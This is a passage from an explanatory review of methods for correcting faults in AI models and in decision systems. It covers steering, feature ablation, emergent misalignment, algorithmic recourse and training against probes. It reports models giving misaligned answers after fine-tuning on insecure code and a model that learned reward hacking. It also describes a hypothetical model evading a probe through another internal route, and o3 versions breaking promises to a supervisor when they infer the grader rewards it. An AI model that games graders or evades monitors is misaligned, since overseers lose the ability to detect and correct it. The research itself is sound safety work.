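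One steering method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), did beat prompting on AxBench in both models at the layer tested. The method trains interventions to imitate what a prompt does to a model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, and in the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

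*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) cast doubt on whether this was an overall gain. It compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two models, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. It tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths, because a single setting can hide how much damage comes with a stronger effect. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. With non-English prompts, steering often still produced the concept, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency.

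A correction can also succeed at the first step and fail later. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could help agents decide when to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On the model Qwen3-8B, one steering method made the right initial decision in 42.00% of cases, compared with 40.50% for prompting, so an overseer who measured only that decision would have chosen steering. But the steering method succeeded at the follow-up in only 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.50% for prompting.

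These comparisons are a good reason to try a prompt first, but they don't show that prompting is enough to correct a serious fault. AxBench tests adding a concept, whereas an overseer often wants to remove a behaviour, sometimes against the wishes of a user who is also writing prompts. The models tested are also small compared with the best ones in use at the end of 2026.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

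Experiments on a biased classifier come closer to correcting a fault, and they have an outside standard for success. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a 70-million-parameter language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could do well by detecting gender alone, and accuracy on more data of the same kind would not expose this.

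The researchers found 67 sparse autoencoder features that influenced the classifier. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, mostly because they concerned gender. They then ablated those 55. They didn't need examples of female professors or male nurses to make these judgements. They used balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, only to check the result.

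| Classifier, tested on balanced data | Correct profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% |
| 55 features ablated | 88% | 54% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the biased data | 93% | 52% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93% | 49% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. Ablating random features made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the features the researchers picked. Ablating those features raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 24% to 76%, and retraining raised it to 89%.

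This is improvement in König and colleagues' sense, because the classifier became better at identifying people's actual professions in cases that its training data lacked. The experiment also meets most of Orgad and colleagues' criteria. But the researchers knew which bias they had created, and each person's profession was on record. An overseer dealing with an unknown fault would have neither advantage. Without balanced data, the overseer also couldn't confirm that the repair had worked.

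*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 successor by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, uses the same idea during fine-tuning. It finds directions for unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without using those concepts. The finished model runs without any ablation. One test fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. The method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without making the models worse at the task they were learning.

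### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues had already reported this effect of insecure code, known as emergent misalignment, in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws but did not mention the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions.

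Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that training on bad advice about health or car repair had a similar effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the training, picked out features that had become more active, and steered with them to see which affected misalignment. The most influential feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

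The feature therefore influences the behaviour. It also became more active after training on several kinds of bad data, which suggests it was not specific to code. In some models trained on a small share of bad data, it became more active even though behavioural tests found no misalignment. This could give an overseer early warning that a good score is misleading.

Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, without using the feature, reduced its measured misalignment to 0%. By Orgad and colleagues' first criterion, a little ordinary fine-tuning was therefore a strong alternative to steering. The feature was more useful for explaining and detecting the fault than for repairing it.

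In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correction generalises across open models. They took a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model and ablated it in others fine-tuned on different data. This removed much of the misaligned behaviour in those models too, so models that learn misalignment from different data seem to represent it similarly.

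A model that scores 0% for misalignment on conversational questions may still be misaligned elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations was more effective. In König and colleagues' terms, the chat-based training achieved acceptance on the chat tests but only partial improvement.

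### Suppression and removal

Steering away from the toxic persona, or ablating it, can suppress a behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, show that a suppressed behaviour can be recovered even while the feature stays off. A reading of zero on that feature is therefore poor evidence that the model can no longer produce the behaviour.

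Retraining doesn't guarantee removal either, since later training may bring the old behaviour back. An overseer who claims removal should be able to show that the behaviour doesn't return in varied situations or under deliberate attempts to restore it. Such attempts can prove that the behaviour remains, but not that it is gone.

Suppressing a mild fault, such as excessive flattery, may be all that users need if the developer controls the only copy of the model and monitors its output. Suppression is much less adequate for a dangerous ability in a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave out the steering.

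## Whether a correction lasts

A correction can pass every test and still stop working when someone retrains the model. Advice to applicants can fail for the same reason. A bank that tells someone to save another $5,000 bases that advice on its current model, which it may have replaced by the time the applicant has the money. Banks retrain because the economy changes or because they find errors in their data. They may also retrain because so many people followed the advice that applicants no longer resemble those in the old data.

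### Advice that holds for a range of models

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that works for every model within a set range of the present one. Their method, ROAR, chooses the recommended features x″ that

minimise the largest value, over all δ in Δ, of loss(M_δ(x″)) + λ × cost(x, x″).

Δ contains the changes that retraining might make, and M_δ is the model after one of them. The loss is high when that model would reject the applicant, and λ sets how heavily the applicant's effort is weighted. The algorithm finds the model change that gives the current recommendation the highest loss, adjusts the recommendation, and repeats.

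In the loan example, suppose retraining could move the weight on savings from 5 to anything between 4.5 and 5.5. At 4.5, the $10,000 raise gives a score of 85,000 + 4.5 × 28,000 = 211,000, which is below 225,000, so the bank refuses again. Without the raise, the applicant's score at this weight is 187,500, and each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 2.35. To be protected against this 10% drop in one weight, the applicant therefore needs a raise of about $16,000, which is about 60% larger than the original.

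Upadhyay and colleagues generated advice from one model and tested it on another trained on corrected or different data. The table shows their results for logistic regression. Each cell gives the average cost, then the share of people for whom the advice still worked. Costs are comparable only within a row.

| New data | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
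| Corrected credit records | 1.02 / 54% | 0.85 / 53% | 3.13 / 94% |
| Business loans from another period | 3.57 / 31% | 1.50 / 16% | 3.14 / 98% |
| Students at another school | 8.37 / 29% | 5.29 / 43% | 10.88 / 67% |

ROAR's advice lasted much better, but it required changes roughly two to four times as large as the least demanding alternative did. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR required changes up to 30 times larger than the paper's own method did. For a neural network, the average recommended change could be larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data.

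Some of this cost arises because existing methods search poorly. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the exact optimum for logistic regression and similar models. The paper compares methods by price, which is the worst-case loss plus the weighted cost. On small-business data, ROAR's price was 63% to 2,500% above the optimum for the same range of models.

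The price also depends on the range of model changes the advice is meant to withstand. Kyaw and colleagues compared a limit on the total change across all weights with a looser limit that lets every weight change by that amount at once. The looser limit raised the optimal price by 14% to 210% for logistic regression. For neural networks, where the algorithms rely on approximations, the price was at least 19 times as high. The advice is protected only against changes within the chosen range. When tested on a model trained on later business data, their method did not always give the best trade-off between cost and success, possibly because the new model differed from the old one by much more than they had allowed for.

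### When many people follow the same advice

Research on robust recourse treats retraining as unrelated to the advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study retraining that the advice itself causes. They call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted for following it, no matter how much of the new data comes from such people.

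In their main example, a company invites programmers to interviews if they have a master's degree or are active on GitHub. Studying for a degree teaches people to program, so a degree will still predict skill even if many applicants get one. GitHub activity is only an effect of skill, and software can generate it. If many applicants use such software, activity stops predicting skill, the next model no longer uses it, and the company rejects applicants who followed its advice to become active.

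König and colleagues also describe a psychiatric hospital that decides whether patients may go out for the day. Let C be a patient's long-term score, Y their true condition that day and E the result of a quick examination, with higher values meaning less risk:

Y := C + U₁

E := Y + U₂

When both noise terms and C have a variance of 1, the best prediction of Y is (C + E)/2, so the hospital approves patients whose two scores add up to at least zero. A patient with −1 on both can get approval by giving different answers that raise E to 1. If many patients do this, E predicts Y less accurately, and the refitted model relies more on C. It then refuses every patient who followed the advice and has a negative long-term score.

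Even acting on a real cause is not always enough. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, and an unobserved trait, autonomy, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. The company therefore refuses people with neither a degree nor any activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

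If these people all get degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18% of them (0.10 ÷ 0.55). Of the original degree holders, 55% were qualified. Once the new graduates make up a fifth of the data, only 43% of active degree holders are qualified, and the refitted model refuses all active degree holders. The degree did help some people, but the original refusal was also evidence of low autonomy, and the new applications don't include that evidence.

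König and colleagues prove that advice survives the shift it causes if it changes only causes of the outcome and at least one further condition holds:

- Neither the decision nor the advice depends on effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The unobserved influences are new each time, like the weather on the day of an examination.
- The unobserved influences persist, but an application after the action reveals as much about them as one before it. This is the case, for example, when all the relationships are linear and the noise simply adds.

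They then simulated applicants and refitted each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In a test based on real college grades, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from counterfactual explanations or from Karimi and colleagues' causal method. The rate did not change in any setting when the advice aimed at improvement instead of acceptance. König and colleagues had deliberately made it easier to act on effects, so the results show how badly such advice can fail but don't measure how often it would.

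### Repeated retraining

Avasarala and colleagues follow the process through many rounds. A lender uses a linear model with weights w, and the recommended action a is the one that maximises a person's predicted score minus the effort it takes. If effort grows with the square of the change, then

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw.

Here C contains the effort needed to change each feature, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and a larger κ makes every change easier. People change their features, the lender refits the model to their new features and true scores, and people respond to the new weights. The loop has settled when refitting gives the same weights.

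An invented example with one feature shows why gaming can keep the loop from settling. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the true score equals the feature, and everyone responds to a weight w by raising the feature by Aw. If the change is a real improvement, the true score rises with it, and refitting returns a weight of 1 every time. If it is pure gaming, the true score stays where it was, and a least-squares fit without a constant term gives

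new weight = 1 ÷ (1 + A²w²).

With A = 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles near 0.68. With A = 3, it goes from 1 to 0.1, 0.92 and 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13 forever. In the second case, applicants would get advice that is out of date by the next round.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that the loop settles if κ is small enough relative to how strongly changes spread through the features. On simulated loan data, full refitting settled quickly for small values of κ but failed to settle at 5, 10 and 15. On credit data from Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every value they tried. The proof covers only values below about 10⁻⁸, so it has little bearing on practice. Models that took people's responses into account also predicted better than one that didn't, and the advantage grew with κ.

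They conclude that advice which ignores causal structure invites gaming, and that causal advice reduces it. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they show where people direct their effort under different costs but do not compare the amount of gaming with and without causal knowledge. The formula for a also depends on the model's weights, not the true score, so it recommends gaming as long as the model rewards it. König and colleagues' simulations are stronger evidence because they directly compare several kinds of advice. They also suggest a narrower conclusion, since restricting advice to causes of the outcome protected applicants, but knowing how features affect one another did not.

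Avasarala and colleagues' setup may also exaggerate the instability. Everyone in it makes the same change, and the linear model has no constant term. With one, the model could largely offset that change without altering its other weights.

### Costs to other applicants

In the example about autonomy, the refitted model also refused people who had degrees from the start and never received advice. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Angela et al., 2023) calls such effects a hidden external cost of recourse. In its simulations, rounds of advice and retraining with several popular methods caused shifts large enough to make recourse impractical in some situations.

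The harm can fall on different parties. As the model adjusts to people who have just crossed its threshold, a bank may lend to more borrowers who are less creditworthy on average. A university that sees more of its students fail may stop giving advice, which harms later applicants. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, adds that "first come, first serve" is a poor policy for offering recourse.

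Even real improvement may not help when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025), four people apply for two places and the cut-off score is 0.51. The two who are refused raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but one of two newcomers scores higher, so one of the reapplicants is refused again. Ceccon and colleagues train a system to set a target score that should remain sufficient for a chosen number of rounds. In their simulations, it balanced lasting success against the effort required of applicants better than existing methods did.

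Something similar could happen in Barez's proposed system, where many experts would permanently correct one model. Each edit would change the model that the system had used to calculate earlier edits, so one doctor's correction could fail because of other doctors' later edits. This is an inference from research on algorithmic recourse.

### Steering vectors and edits after further training

A steering vector is a stored list of numbers, so further training leaves it as it was but changes the model around it. For a small vector v, the effect on some output score is gᵀv, where g is the score's gradient at the layer where the overseer adds v. Suppose training can change g by a vector of length at most ρ. In the worst case, the effect falls to

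gᵀv − ρ‖v‖.

This has the same form as robust recourse, with the steering vector in place of the applicant's action. If g has a length of 1 and ρ is 0.2, a vector along g must be 1.25 units long to guarantee an effect of 1, instead of 1 unit. Part of the limit that Miller and colleagues proved for unwanted changes grows with the square of the strength, so the extra strength would raise that part by 56%. If ρ is 1 or more, no strength is enough to guarantee the effect.

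An overseer seldom knows ρ, but the training method affects it. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how much a network's gradients change when a developer fine-tunes it on slightly different data. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the change in the weights is at most

√(L × d ÷ γ) + a small constant,

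where d is the distance between the old and new data, L measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Smaller changes in the weights in turn limit the change in the gradients. In their experiments, stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions made explanations more stable, even among models of similar accuracy. These were small networks working on tables of data, and the gradients concerned inputs, not internal features. Still, the result suggests that a developer could choose training settings partly to help corrections last.

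Experiments on emergent misalignment offer more direct evidence about language models. OpenAI's "toxic persona" direction influenced GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and found that it also worked in others fine-tuned from the same starting model. A direction can therefore keep working after at least some fine-tuning. Neither experiment tested whether a correction to a deployed model lasts through months of updates.

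A correction is harder to keep when the new model is trained from scratch, and the comparison with lending no longer holds. A bank's new model still takes salary as an input, but the 300th number in a new network's activations has no particular relation to the 300th number in the old one, so an old steering vector would point in an arbitrary direction. The overseer can keep the pairs of texts that produced the vector, use them to build a new one, and test again whether it controls the behaviour.

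Further training affects weight edits differently, because it can alter the edited weights themselves. It may also teach the model the fault again if the data that caused it are still in the training set. Marks and colleagues could retrain their classifier of professors and nurses on the biased data without bringing back its reliance on gender, but only because the gender features stayed ablated. A one-off edit does not provide this protection if the developer then trains on the old data.

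A developer can rerun the tests after every update and repeat the correction if it has failed, but an applicant who has spent two years on a degree loses far more if the advice to get it no longer applies.

### Training against a detector

A developer with an accurate probe for a fault might also use it to train the fault away, by minimising

task loss + μ × probe reading,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The danger is the same as with GitHub activity. The reading predicted the fault while nothing in training acted on it, and it may stop doing so once training rewards a low value.

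Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks whenever two internal quantities, x and y, add up to more than 3. Both are 2 when it cheats, and a probe measures x. The penalty pushes x down to 0, so the sum falls to 2 and the cheating stops. But if cheating still earns a better score, further training can raise y to 4. The model then cheats as before while the probe reads zero. Because x was a real cause of the cheating, showing beforehand that changing x affects cheating would not have ruled out this result. Recourse research recommends acting on causes, but that offers less protection when training can produce the same fault through a different cause.

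Preventative steering and Casademunt and colleagues' ablation during fine-tuning are some evidence that developers can successfully use internal features in training. But these methods add or delete a direction during training and don't reward a low probe reading, so moving the concept to where a probe can't detect it brings no benefit. The results therefore don't show that penalising a probe's reading would work equally well.

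Other experiments show that models can have alternative routes to the same behaviour. Cui and colleagues recovered suppressed behaviour while the feature for it stayed off, and later layers often compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one. These experiments didn't train models against a probe either, so they make evasion plausible but don't show how often it would occur. That probably depends on how much reward the fault still brings. Removing that reward, for instance by fixing the tests that a model can cheat on, would weaken the pressure towards evasion with or without a probe.

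### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

A probe used in this way acts as a grader, an automated process that scores a model's output during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI have studied what models learn from graders in general. Their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

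To separate the two, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. For the other, they said the reverse. The measure is

(rate of the style when graders want it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and graders don't).

The conflict between graders and users is essential. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al.) describes a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading only that EU law favoured a style, the model inferred that the leadership favoured it too.

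They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
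|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it inferred the grader wanted, but a tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that the later version was more honest.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. On one coding style, the gap was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The method is limited because fine-tuning on the documents affects more than one belief. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The results also cover mainly coding tasks, and the versions tested differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

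For overseers, the main implication is that a correction made by training may last only while the model expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward but not its preferences. Adding more varied training examples might not help, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward would score well on those too. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

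The study's findings apply less to steering or editing a finished model, because those corrections involve no grader during training and so give the model no opportunity to learn what one rewards. The model does have that opportunity if the overseer fine-tunes it until a probe or a second model approves, as in Barez's example of the investigator that checks for the influence of hair colour. To test such a correction, an overseer could adapt the study's experiment by fine-tuning two copies of the corrected model on opposite claims about what graders reward, then checking whether the fault returns in either.

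Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's evidence from inside its models. A monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the model had written nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned.

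If a developer made such steering a permanent part of training, that loss of reward could lead the model to regain the lost behaviour. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the behaviour could gradually return through features that the steering does not change. To check for this, the developer would need probes that were not used in training, and tests of behaviour in situations where the model does not think it is being graded.
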